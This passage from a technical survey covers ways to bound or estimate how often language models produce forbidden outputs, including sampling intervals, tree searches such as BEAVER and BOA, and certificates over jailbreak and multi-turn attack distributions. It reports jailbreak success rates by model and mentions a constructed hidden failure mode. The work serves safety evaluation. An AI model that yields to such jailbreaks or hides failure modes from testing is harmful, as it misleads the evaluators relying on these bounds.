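Cohen's own proposal covers everything a user produces after any number of queries. It compares the real world with one in which developers trained the model without a given work. If the user's probability of copying that work is at most β in the world without it, the guarantee limits the probability in the real world.

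Differentially private training, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model, provides such a guarantee if each work's protected expression appears in only one item. The probability of copying is then at most about e^ε · β · N, where ε is now the privacy parameter, β is the chance of accidental copying, and N is the number of copyrighted works in the data. For ε = 5 and N = 200,000, e^ε · N is about 3 × 10⁷, so a β of one in a billion gives a bound of 3%. Cohen considers the result mostly of theoretical interest because of the factor N. It would be even harder to apply to dangerous knowledge, which is rarely confined to one document.

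Selecting each answer from 64 drafts can raise its probability by a factor of up to 64, or six bits. The risks from separate answers only add up, so the chance that a single answer contains the typical 50-token excerpt stays below 10⁻⁶⁰ even after 10,000 queries. If the excerpt may be spread over several answers, the factors multiply, and after 38 queries they total 228 bits, close to the excerpt's 230.

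Vijayavallabh notes that this limit matters only if the rule that picks the drafts is coordinated with the user. An operator who cannot exclude that would have to apply a single limit jointly to all users who might pool their answers. At ten requests a second, the service would reach that limit in under four seconds.

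## Bounds on what one fixed prompt produces

Bounds that hold for every prompt usually become vacuous when summed over the whole forbidden set F. For a single prompt x₀, researchers can directly bound h(x₀), the total probability of F. They can sample answers and count the harmful ones, which gives bounds that hold with a stated confidence, or add up the exact probabilities of possible answers, which gives bounds that are certain.

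### Counting harmful samples

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent answers to x₀, and the judge labels k of them harmful. In 1934 the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published exact bounds for such counts. The upper bound at confidence 1 − α is the value p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing at most k harmful answers if the true probability is p. It falls as p rises, so if h(x₀) were above the solution, a count of k or fewer would have a probability below α. The lower bound solves the same equation with the sum running from k to n. A two-sided interval uses α/2 for each bound.

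If no answer is harmful, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = α, and therefore

$$p = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Three hundred clean answers give a bound of 1%. A bound of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion clean answers to this one prompt, or nine and a half years of sampling at ten answers a second. If one of the answers is harmful, the same bound takes 4.7 billion answers. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra answers than lowering the bound, since moving from 95% to 99% only changes 3/n to 4.6/n.

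*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the upper bound to test models trained to forget certain information. Tests with greedy decoding suggested that the models had forgotten it, but sampling recovered most or all of it. For judges that score leaks between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a bound that holds for every cut-off at once. It adds √(ln(1/α)/2n) to the observed share of answers above the cut-off. With 1,000 clean answers, this bound is 3.9%, compared with 0.3% from Clopper–Pearson.

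The lower bound is zero until a harmful answer is sampled, and then it jumps above zero. An evaluator has to fix the number of samples, n, in advance, because deciding when to stop based on the results so far invalidates the stated confidence.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, Q. Each harmful answer y is weighted by M(y | x₀)/Q(y | x₀) to correct for the altered probabilities. This gives an estimate rather than a bound, because a finite sample can miss a kind of harmful answer that Q seldom produces but the original model gives more often. The estimate is then far too low.

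### Adding up branches

The possible answers to x₀ form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a complete answer. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. Software can compute this product without sampling. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful leaves would give h(x₀) exactly, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 and answers of 128 tokens there are about 10^654 leaves.

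Adding up the probabilities of only the harmful leaves found so far still gives a lower bound on h(x₀), because the leaves are separate outcomes and the unvisited ones cannot lower the total. This bound is certain because it contains no sampling error.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a memorised passage from *The Great Gatsby* and sampled each next token from the 40 most probable. Three continuations that matched the book exactly or almost exactly had probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%. The model therefore reproduces the passage nearly verbatim at least 35.8% of the time.

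Cooper and colleagues search for such continuations by keeping only the most probable partial answers at each step. For a passage that Llama 2 7B reproduces about 1% of the time, their lower bound reached 89.4% of the value estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The method suits memorised text because a few continuations have most of the probability. Harmful answers may instead be spread over many wordings, and a well-trained model's most probable partial answers are mostly refusals.

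### A search guided by internal features

Nazeri and colleagues search directly for harmful branches. They require F to be closed, meaning that if a partial answer is in F, so is every continuation of it. The set of answers containing a banned word is closed, but the set of answers that make a false medical claim and never correct it is not, because a later sentence may correct the claim. When F is closed, the search can stop at a harmful prefix and count its whole probability, which includes all its continuations.

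The search chooses branches using the vectors that the model computes in its layers. To find a harmful direction for each prompt, the researchers collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. A branch scores highly if it is probable and its vectors point in that direction. The program repeatedly extends the highest-scoring branch and adds the probability of each harmful prefix it finds to the total. If the direction is poorly chosen, the search finds less, but the total is still a correct lower bound.

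The table shows all seven experiments at temperature 1.0, with decoding restricted to the ten most probable tokens. Each method had a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | 95% interval from sampling | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives, for an authorised user | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
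| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosives | 0 to 0.064 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0.006 to 0.161 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A lower bound on the probability of a forbidden answer proves danger if it exceeds what the operator can tolerate. A service that received the second prompt ten times a second would give more than 130 forbidden answers a year on average, so it could not meet a limit of one a year. Sampling had found no harmful answer to this prompt. At the same request rate, the bound for Phi-4 guarantees an average of only one forbidden answer in about 140,000 years. This bound is positive, which shows only that the restriction to ten tokens did not reduce the probability to zero.

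Even a very small lower bound doesn't prove safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. It did miss most of them in the last two rows, where ordinary sampling found harmful answers to both prompts and the lower ends of its intervals are about six million and ten trillion times the certain bounds. The certain bound is most useful when harmful answers are too rare to appear in a sample but concentrated enough for a search to find.

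### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound requires counting the harmless branches too. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, which they have since revised, divide the explored tree into harmless answers, harmful answers and unresolved branches. If H is the total probability of the harmful answers and U that of the unresolved branches, then

$$H \le h(x_0) \le H + U.$$

The upper bound counts every continuation of an unresolved branch as harmful. Extending a branch divides its probability among its continuations, which leaves U, the total probability of unresolved branches, unchanged. When the judge labels a complete answer, that answer's probability is removed from U, so the interval between the bounds can only shrink. An evaluator can stop at any time and still have two correct bounds.

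Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a computer command. The rule forbids deleting files, changing permissions and reading the password file. One run of the model gives the probabilities for the first token: "ls" (list files) has 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" (delete) 0.12, "chmod" (change permissions) 0.05, and two other tokens 0.08 in total. BEAVER always extends the most probable unresolved branch. After eight runs, it has found harmless commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one harmful command with probability 0.09, which leaves 0.33 unresolved. So h(x₀) lies between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge may reject "rm" and "chmod" as soon as they appear, five runs are enough, and the lower bound rises to 0.17.

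Early rejection requires a closed rule, as in the method of Nazeri and colleagues. The first version of BEAVER accepted only closed rules. The current version also accepts other rules if the judge is deterministic and can label every complete answer. The three rules in the experiments forbid email addresses from a list of 3,294, code that matches known insecure patterns, and text that a classifier scores as toxic.

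The number of model runs depends on the tolerance, which is the highest probability that any single unresolved branch may have. To reach a tolerance of 0.001, any method of this kind must extend every branch with a probability above 0.001. BEAVER extends only those branches, so no method of this kind can use fewer runs. At each length, fewer than 1,000 branches have a probability above 0.001, because the probabilities of all branches of that length add up to at most 1. The unresolved branches can still have a large total probability, even though each has a probability of at most 0.001.

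The next table shows this for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 300 prompts per task and answers of at most 32 tokens. "Risky" means h(x₀) is provably above 10%, "safe" means it is provably at most 10%, and "open" means the bounds prove neither.

| Task | Tolerance | Runs of the model per prompt | Average gap between bounds | Risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 10⁻² | 219 | 0.393 | 100 / 24 / 176 |
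| Insecure code | 10⁻³ | 1,161 | 0.247 | 104 / 53 / 143 |
| Insecure code | 10⁻⁴ | 6,126 | 0.153 | 108 / 93 / 99 |
| Toxic text | 10⁻² | 82 | 0.268 | 48 / 134 / 118 |
| Toxic text | 10⁻³ | 561 | 0.224 | 53 / 144 / 103 |
| Toxic text | 10⁻⁴ | 4,068 | 0.178 | 54 / 151 / 95 |

Each step takes five to seven times as much computation as the one before, and on insecure code it narrows the gap by less than 40%. At that rate, narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁹ would take about forty more steps, which is computationally infeasible. BEAVER also saves time by leaving the least probable tokens unexplored and counting them as unresolved. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, these tokens alone added about 0.02 to the upper bound on both tasks, averaged over five models.

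Email addresses are easier because they are short and only a few are likely. With a tolerance of 0.01, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt for the five models (4 to 70 billion parameters), and the average gap was at most 0.043.

Refusals are hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways. In one test, a version of Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, and 301 of the sampled reasoning texts concluded that it should refuse a toxic request. BEAVER then bounded the answer that followed each text. It certified nine answers as risky and one as safe, and left the other 291 undecided.

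With the same budget, BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than the search by Nazeri and colleagues. For example, it certified 47 of 50 toxicity prompts to Gemma-3-12B, while the search certified 20. It also beat a method that samples complete answers and adds up their exact probabilities. But for a limit as loose as 10%, Clopper–Pearson is hard to beat, because even a loose bound takes many runs to establish with certainty. If none of 29 sampled answers is harmful, h(x₀) is below 10% with 95% confidence, and 29 answers of 32 tokens take at most 928 runs. That is fewer than BEAVER's average on insecure code at a tolerance of 10⁻³, where it left almost half of the prompts undecided.

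### Searching for one likely answer

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask a narrower question, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, decoding settings and a judge, is there a harmful answer whose probability is at least some threshold τ? Under greedy decoding, there is only one answer to check. If the model samples from ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-token answers.

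Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the threshold depends on the length n:

$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n,$$

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled answer. The main experiments use ε = 10⁻⁴. Lin and colleagues describe this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but that is true only when Lₙ is close to 1. If Lₙ is 0.00003, as for 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, an answer at the threshold appears about once in 330 million generations.

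Their system, BOA, presented at MLSys 2026, first samples ten answers. If none is both harmful and above the threshold, it searches the tree, using a judge's scores for partial answers to decide where to look next. BOA may find a harmful answer above the threshold. It may exhaust all branches above the threshold without finding one, in which case none exists, apart from any missed through shortcuts such as considering only the 512 most probable tokens. Or it may run out of time, in which case it remains unknown whether such an answer exists.

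With ten minutes per prompt, BOA found harmful answers for between 7.0% and 95.3% of 128 prompts, depending on which of eight open models it searched. For Llama 3.1 8B, it found them for 24.2% of prompts, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling with as many tokens. But the search timed out on another 69.5%, so it was exhaustive for only eight of the 128 prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was exhaustive for 58. Lin and colleagues therefore call BOA a falsification tool, not a formal verifier.

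Even an exhaustive search that finds nothing gives no practical bound on h(x₀), because many wordings that each fall below the threshold can add up. VALID's bounds on single strings have the same problem. BEAVER avoids it by counting the unresolved branches together.

### What the bounds take on trust

All of these methods treat the judge's labels as correct, but the judges are often crude. In six of the seven experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, the judge was a list of banned words. The list for one of the bank robbery prompts included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned guns would have counted as harmful. Suresh and colleagues varied the score at which their classifier counts text as toxic. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. In a test of BOA on Llama 2, the discovery rate was 35% with a word filter and 70%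 with another judge. Lin and colleagues adopted the second judge for its high discovery rate, but a judge that mislabels harmless answers as harmful would also have a high rate.

The bounds also apply only to the decoding settings used to compute them. BOA's discovery rate rose from 24% to over 90% when Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose among a fixed number of tokens at each step instead of using its default settings. Thirty of the 128 prompts seemed safe under the default settings but not under slightly different ones. Less random settings make certification easier. With greedy decoding, BEAVER resolved every prompt for Qwen3-4B, and the number of risky toxicity prompts fell from 52 to 31.

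Every search limits the length of an answer, to 128 tokens for Nazeri and colleagues and to 16 or 32 for BEAVER, which treats an answer that reaches the limit as complete. If a model writes a polite introduction of 32 tokens and then gives dangerous instructions, BEAVER classifies the answer as harmless. Raising the limit increases the number of likely branches, and Suresh and colleagues name longer answers as the next problem to solve.

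Sampling requires only asking the model questions, so a customer or regulator can do it from outside. The tree methods also need the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every step, and the search by Nazeri and colleagues needs the model's internal vectors as well. Only developers testing their own models, or people testing open-weight models, can therefore use these methods. The proof is exact for a given set of probabilities, but the probabilities the server computes can vary slightly from run to run. When Suresh and colleagues repeated BEAVER with identical settings, between three and six of 300 prompts changed category.

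## Bounds for prompts drawn from a distribution

A bound for one fixed prompt covers only that prompt. The distribution claim instead bounds the average of h(x) over prompts drawn from D. Evaluators draw a prompt from D, let the model answer once, and ask the judge whether the answer is harmful. The chance of a harmful answer equals this average, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to n independent repetitions just as it does for a single prompt.

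The interval's width depends on n and the count, but not on how many prompts D contains. Fifty clean draws give a two-sided 95% interval from 0 to 7.1%, whether D covers 5,000 prompts or 10^102. The interval's meaning depends entirely on D, so most of the research effort goes into designing D.

### Random text before a question

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, a framework for certifying that a model treats demographic groups alike. It starts from a small set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women, and for which a good answer would not depend on the group. For each sample, it draws a random prefix, puts it in front of every prompt in the set, and uses a bias detector to compare the model's answers. The certificate bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias.

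The researchers used three distributions of prefixes: random tokens, random variations on publicly known jailbreaks, and random noise added to the embedding vectors of such a jailbreak. The last requires access to the model's embeddings, so it works only for open models. Each certificate used 50 samples at 95% confidence and took one or two minutes. The table shows results for 250 prompt sets about men and women in various professions. The intervals are averages over all the certificates.

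| Model | Unbiased, random tokens | Unbiased, varied jailbreaks | Test with one fixed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.83 | 74.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 99.8% |

GPT-4 showed almost no bias with the fixed jailbreak but some with the varied jailbreaks. The intervals for random tokens are close to 0.93 to 1.00, the best possible with 50 samples.

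Each certificate applies to one prompt set. At 95% confidence, about 12 of the 250 intervals could be wrong. The detector is a larger source of error, since it matched human judgments of bias in only 76% of cases. It also counts a refusal to answer as unbiased, so a model that always refuses would get a perfect score. Chaudhary and colleagues call their certificates average-case because there is no proof that their prefixes are the worst ones.

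### Whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, extended the approach to multi-turn conversations. They used 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime, each with one harmful target request. For each scenario, they had language models write 100 milder queries related to the target. The queries form a graph in which an edge joins two queries if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A random walk on this graph produces a conversation whose questions follow from one another. Five different queries from a pool of 100 can form about nine billion sequences, which is too many to test.

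The certificate bounds the probability that at least one answer in the conversation reveals what the target request asks for, as judged by GPT-4o. The first of the four distributions consists of randomly chosen queries, sometimes with a known jailbreak added. The other three consist of ordinary walks, walks that must end near the target request, and walks in which the next query depends on whether the model refused the last one. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each scenario and distribution and computed 95% intervals. The table gives the median interval over the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

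| Model | Random queries, some with a jailbreak | Ordinary walks | Walks ending near the target | Walks that react to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Nova Premier | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

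The paper's headline result, a certified lower bound of 70% for the worst model, is based on DeepSeek-R1's 0.72, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. This figure is a median over scenarios, so it does not bound the model's failure rate in general. The lower bound was smaller in about half of the scenarios.

The table also shows how much the result depends on D. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower bound is about seven times as high for walks that end near the target as for random queries with jailbreaks. For DeepSeek-R1, the bound is higher for random queries with jailbreaks. An evaluator who used only one of these distributions would misjudge how far apart the two models are.

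### A language for writing distributions

The intervals are valid only if the samples are independent and all come from D. A hand-written test script can easily violate this, for example by drawing one jailbreak and reusing it in all 50 prompts. The results would then depend on that single draw, and the interval would be much too narrow.

*Lumos* is a programming language designed to prevent such errors. The programmer describes the possible scenarios as a graph whose nodes and edges carry pieces of text. The program draws random parts of this graph, inserts their text into templates to make prompts, and passes the judged answers to a statistical certifier. The samples are independent by construction. LLMCert-B and the conversation walks can both be written as *Lumos* programs, and changing the distribution takes a few lines of code.

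The method also handles images. In one application, the graph describes traffic scenes, and other software turns each sampled scene into a picture for a model that gives driving advice. For right turns in the rain, Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of giving an incorrect or unsafe answer. In another application, at 95% confidence, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

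Specifying a certificate's prompt distribution in a formal language makes the distribution explicit, so others can inspect or criticise it, but can't establish that it resembles what users or attackers will type.

### The share of risky prompts

A model that fails occasionally on every prompt can have the same average failure rate over D as one that always fails on a few. To distinguish these cases, Suresh and colleagues drew 300 random prompts from a distribution and used BEAVER's exact bounds for each prompt to count the risky ones (those with a proven failure rate above 10%). They then computed an interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

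Each prompt combines an ordinary test request with a system prompt that urges the model to comply. The table gives the lower ends of the 95% intervals.

| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

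At 99% confidence, these figures fall by only one or two points. On email addresses, the five intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that any model leaks less than the others. Qwen3-4B's figure of 45.2% implies that it leaks an address in at least 4.5% of its answers on average over the distribution, since each risky prompt produces a leak more than 10% of the time.

The upper ends of the published intervals don't limit the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided and the intervals treat these as not risky. A valid upper limit has to count every prompt that BEAVER did not prove safe as risky. On toxic text, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 undecided ones. The true share of risky prompts therefore lies between about 14% and 58%, compared with the published range of 14% to 23%.

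These distributions are also small, with 10,000 prompts for email addresses, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxic text. At the reported averages of 0.4 to 4.7 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check every prompt in any of the three in under six hours. That would remove the sampling error, but the result would still cover at most 10,000 prompts.

### Bounding the judge's errors

All of these certificates assume that the judge's labels are correct. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a judge is wrong. Its D combines a distribution of prompts with a fixed model that answers them, and the judge's error rate R is the share of prompt–answer pairs where its label differs from the reference label.

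The simplest way to bound R is to test the judge on labelled examples that its developers kept out of training. When labels are scarce, developers would rather train on all of them. But a judge can memorise its training examples, so its error rate on them, R̂, may be far too low. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, corrects for this with a measure of the judge's complexity. Here the measure is b, the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β:

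$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R \,\|\, R) \;\le\; \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n},$$

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are.

The bound includes the term b ln 2 because the judge is chosen after seeing the data. If a single judge is fixed in advance, its error rate on a sample is rarely far below its true error rate. But training selects among a huge number of possible judges, and some of them will have a low error rate on the sample by luck. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability among all possible judges and gives a judge with a b-bit description a share of about 2^−b. A judge with a longer description gets a smaller share, so it needs a wider margin.

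Suppose a judge errs on 18% of its training examples, its description takes 100 bits, and β is 0.05. The formula gives an upper bound on its true error rate of 38% with 792 examples and 19% with 300,567. If the description took a million bits, the bound would be about 97% even with the larger sample.

Descriptions as short as 100 bits are possible because they cover only the changes made in training. The judges start from existing guards with up to 8 billion parameters. Developers fixed these parameters before seeing the data, so they add no bits to the description. The researchers' most compact method adjusts as little as one number per layer, rounds it to two bits, and uses one common scale for all layers. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the adjustments and the scale together take 80 bits. The table gives the range over five guards at β = 0.05.

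| Dataset | Examples | Upper bound on error | Error on separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 36.0% to 39.5% | 14.3% to 20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% to 30.5% | 13.4% to 20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% to 32.2% | 13.9% to 28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% to 22.6% | 16.2% to 21.3% |

The bounds were vacuous on all four datasets with standard LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that changes many more numbers. On BeaverTails, the descriptions took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The compact judges trade some accuracy for their bounds, with error rates on the BeaverTails test examples 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

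Held-out data often gives a better bound than the PAC-Bayes method. On the two smallest datasets, holding out about 10% of the examples was enough to beat the PAC-Bayes bound, as was 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three points of each other. The PAC-Bayes method is most useful when developers can spare almost no labels for testing.

A bound on the judge's errors can correct a certificate that relies on the judge. If the judge labels at most a share p of answers harmful, and errs on at most a share R of answers from the same distribution, then the true share of harmful answers is at most p + R. But the best bound in the table is 17%, so even if the judge labelled no answers harmful, the true share could still be as high as 17%. The error rate also counts false alarms and missed harms equally. If 10% of answers are harmful, a program that labels everything harmless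 has an error rate of 10%, which is lower than any of these bounds.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the training examples came from. Lamb and colleagues list four changes that void it: a different model generating the answers, different decoding settings, a new system prompt, or a different mix of prompts. The original mix may include attacks, as it does in Egida. But once people start writing prompts to fool this judge, the mix changes and the developers need a new labelled sample.

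### Why the bound does not reach an attacker

If a certificate shows that the average of h(x) over D is at most p, any set of prompts with total probability below p could still produce harmful answers every time. For example, if D is uniform over the roughly 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, a certified failure rate of one in a billion would allow about 10^93 prompts that always produce harmful answers.

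An evaluator cannot feasibly rule out a single failing prompt by drawing more samples, because that would take about 3 × 10^102 draws without a failure, which is more than the number of prompts.

LLMCert-B's random-token prefixes show how drawing a prompt at random differs from choosing one. Any string of the chosen length can occur, including undiscovered jailbreaks. But a sample of 50 will almost never contain a jailbreak, and Mistral-7B appears to give unbiased responses at least 92% of the time. Under the distribution built from known jailbreaks, the upper bound for the same model is 42%. The gap between results on random and chosen prompts can be total, as it was for the small filter that Kumar and colleagues attacked with 12-token suffixes.

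A distribution claim covers an attacker who draws his prompts from D, or whose whole strategy is part of D, as in the walks that react to refusals. Proving the bound for every possible D, to cover all attackers, amounts to proving it for every prompt, because a distribution can put all its probability on one prompt.

A high lower bound on the failure rate over D is also evidence about attackers, because the worst prompt is at least as bad as the average one. If a model fails on at least 72% of random conversations, an attacker can get that success rate by drawing conversations from the same distribution, and a more skilful one may do better. A low upper bound is evidence only about users whose prompts resemble those drawn from D. The most informative results from LLMCert-B, the conversation walks and BEAVER are all proofs of failure, so they are evidence about attackers too.

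### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even though a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how to estimate the probability of such an event for a precisely specified D. In their experiments with small transformers and greedy decoding, the event is that the model outputs a particular token t:

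$$q_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

They compare two kinds of method. One is importance sampling, which reweights prompts in the way described earlier for the answers to one prompt. It searches for prompts that lead to t and samples from a distribution Q that favours them.

Activation extrapolation does not need a prompt that leads to t. It runs the model on samples from D, fits a distribution to the internal values that determine the next token, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model outputs t. One version, QLD, splits each internal vector into a part that points towards t and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations, some of which may produce t even if none of the samples did.

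Both approaches beat plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the search misses a whole family of prompts that lead to t. QLD assumes that the two parts of the vector are independent, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up that studies probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, points out that the method only makes them uncorrelated. If the vectors don't follow a normal distribution, the parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate. For example, a strong push towards t might occur only with remainders that favour some other token even more. QLD would then count combinations that the model never produces.

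Worst-case behaviour motivates this work, because a change in the distribution can make a rare failure common. Adversarial training needs a prompt that makes the model fail, whereas an estimate of the probability of failure can be positive before anyone has found such a prompt. Developers could therefore train a model to reduce this estimate. But a failure probability of 10^−9 is 93 orders of magnitude above the probability of one 20-token prompt, and Wu and Hilton call for new methods to give stronger guarantees.

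### Forecasting from the largest risks observed

A service may receive far more queries after launch than its developers could test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest test queries to predict behaviour at that scale. For each query, they compute the probability that the model gives a specified harmful output, which is h(x) for a narrow F. They then forecast the highest such probability among the queries received after launch, the share of those queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the total risk.

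The method borrows from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If the risk scores have a Gumbel tail, the share of queries above a score s eventually falls exponentially as s rises:

$$\Pr(\text{score} > s) \approx e^{-(s-a)/b}.$$

On a logarithmic scale, the fraction of queries scoring above a given value follows a straight line, so one can fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the highest scores observed and extend it. If one query in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the forecast is that one in a million will score above 6.

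Jones and colleagues tested this on thresholds that fewer than one query in a test set of m would be expected to exceed. Because the probability of a complete output is usually tiny, they used the probabilities of revealing keywords instead. They report that the forecasts were effective in all their settings, even for behaviour that never appeared in the test set. Forecasts that assumed a log-normal distribution did much worse. They underestimated the extreme scores only moderately, but this made them severely underestimate how often queries would exceed the threshold. In the example above, placing the whole line one unit too low would make the forecast share ten times too small.

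The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Neither assumption holds when an attacker searches for the worst query. The forecast would also miss a hidden failure, such as the puzzle-solving mode of the model that Ball and colleagues constructed, because the scores of ordinary queries would show no sign of it.

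### When an estimate is more useful than a certificate

None of these estimates is an upper bound with a proven confidence level, because we can't verify their assumptions from the data. Importance sampling can, however, give a certified lower bound. If Q is fixed in advance and its probabilities are known, the average estimate over many repetitions is at most the true value. By Markov's inequality, the estimate then exceeds 20 times the true value in at most 5% of repetitions, so a twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound at 95% confidence. No similar argument gives an upper bound, since a family of failures that Q never produces doesn't affect the estimate.

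An operator may still learn more from an estimate than from a bound. For the service with 3.2 × 10^8 requests a year, the bound of about 1% from 300 clean samples would allow 3.2 million harmful answers a year. If the forecast rate is 10^−8 and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the operator would expect between 0.3 and 32 harmful answers a year, which is precise enough to decide how many people should review incidents. Operators can also compare the forecast with what happens after launch and correct it, as long as users don't change their behaviour.

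## Guarantees that hold by construction

Most of the bounds so far limit how likely a forbidden output is. Ordinary software outside the model can also make such an output impossible by controlling what leaves the system. The guarantee then holds for every prompt with ε = 0, and its proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how well it was trained.

The simplest such system is a fixed answer list. Suppose a bank's staff write and approve 200 answers, and the model only chooses which one to send. If none of these answers is in F, then h(x) = 0 for every x in V*. Even an attacker with full control of the model could only choose among the 200 approved answers. The program that always refuses is a list with one entry. A longer list is more useful, but it has no answer to questions the staff did not foresee.

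### Removing tokens before the draw

Constrained decoding extends this idea to sets that are too large to list. The operator describes the permitted outputs as a formal language L, such as all valid dates or all texts in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the valid next tokens after a partial output s as

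$$c(s) = \{v \in V : svy \in L \text{ for some string } y\}.$$

At each step, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. It allows the end marker only if the text so far is in L. Every partial output can therefore still be extended to a text in L, and every finished output is in L. An output that reaches the length limit may be incomplete, so the software has to discard it.

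Suppose a shop uses a model to sort messages, and the output must be "refund", "repair" or "other", each a single token. For one prompt, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, perhaps as the start of a harmful answer, and gives the three labels 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The software removes "Sure" and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.10. The output is then "refund" with probability 0.6, "repair" with 0.3 and "other" with 0.1. The harmful answer cannot appear, but if the right label is "other", the system is wrong 90% of the time. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

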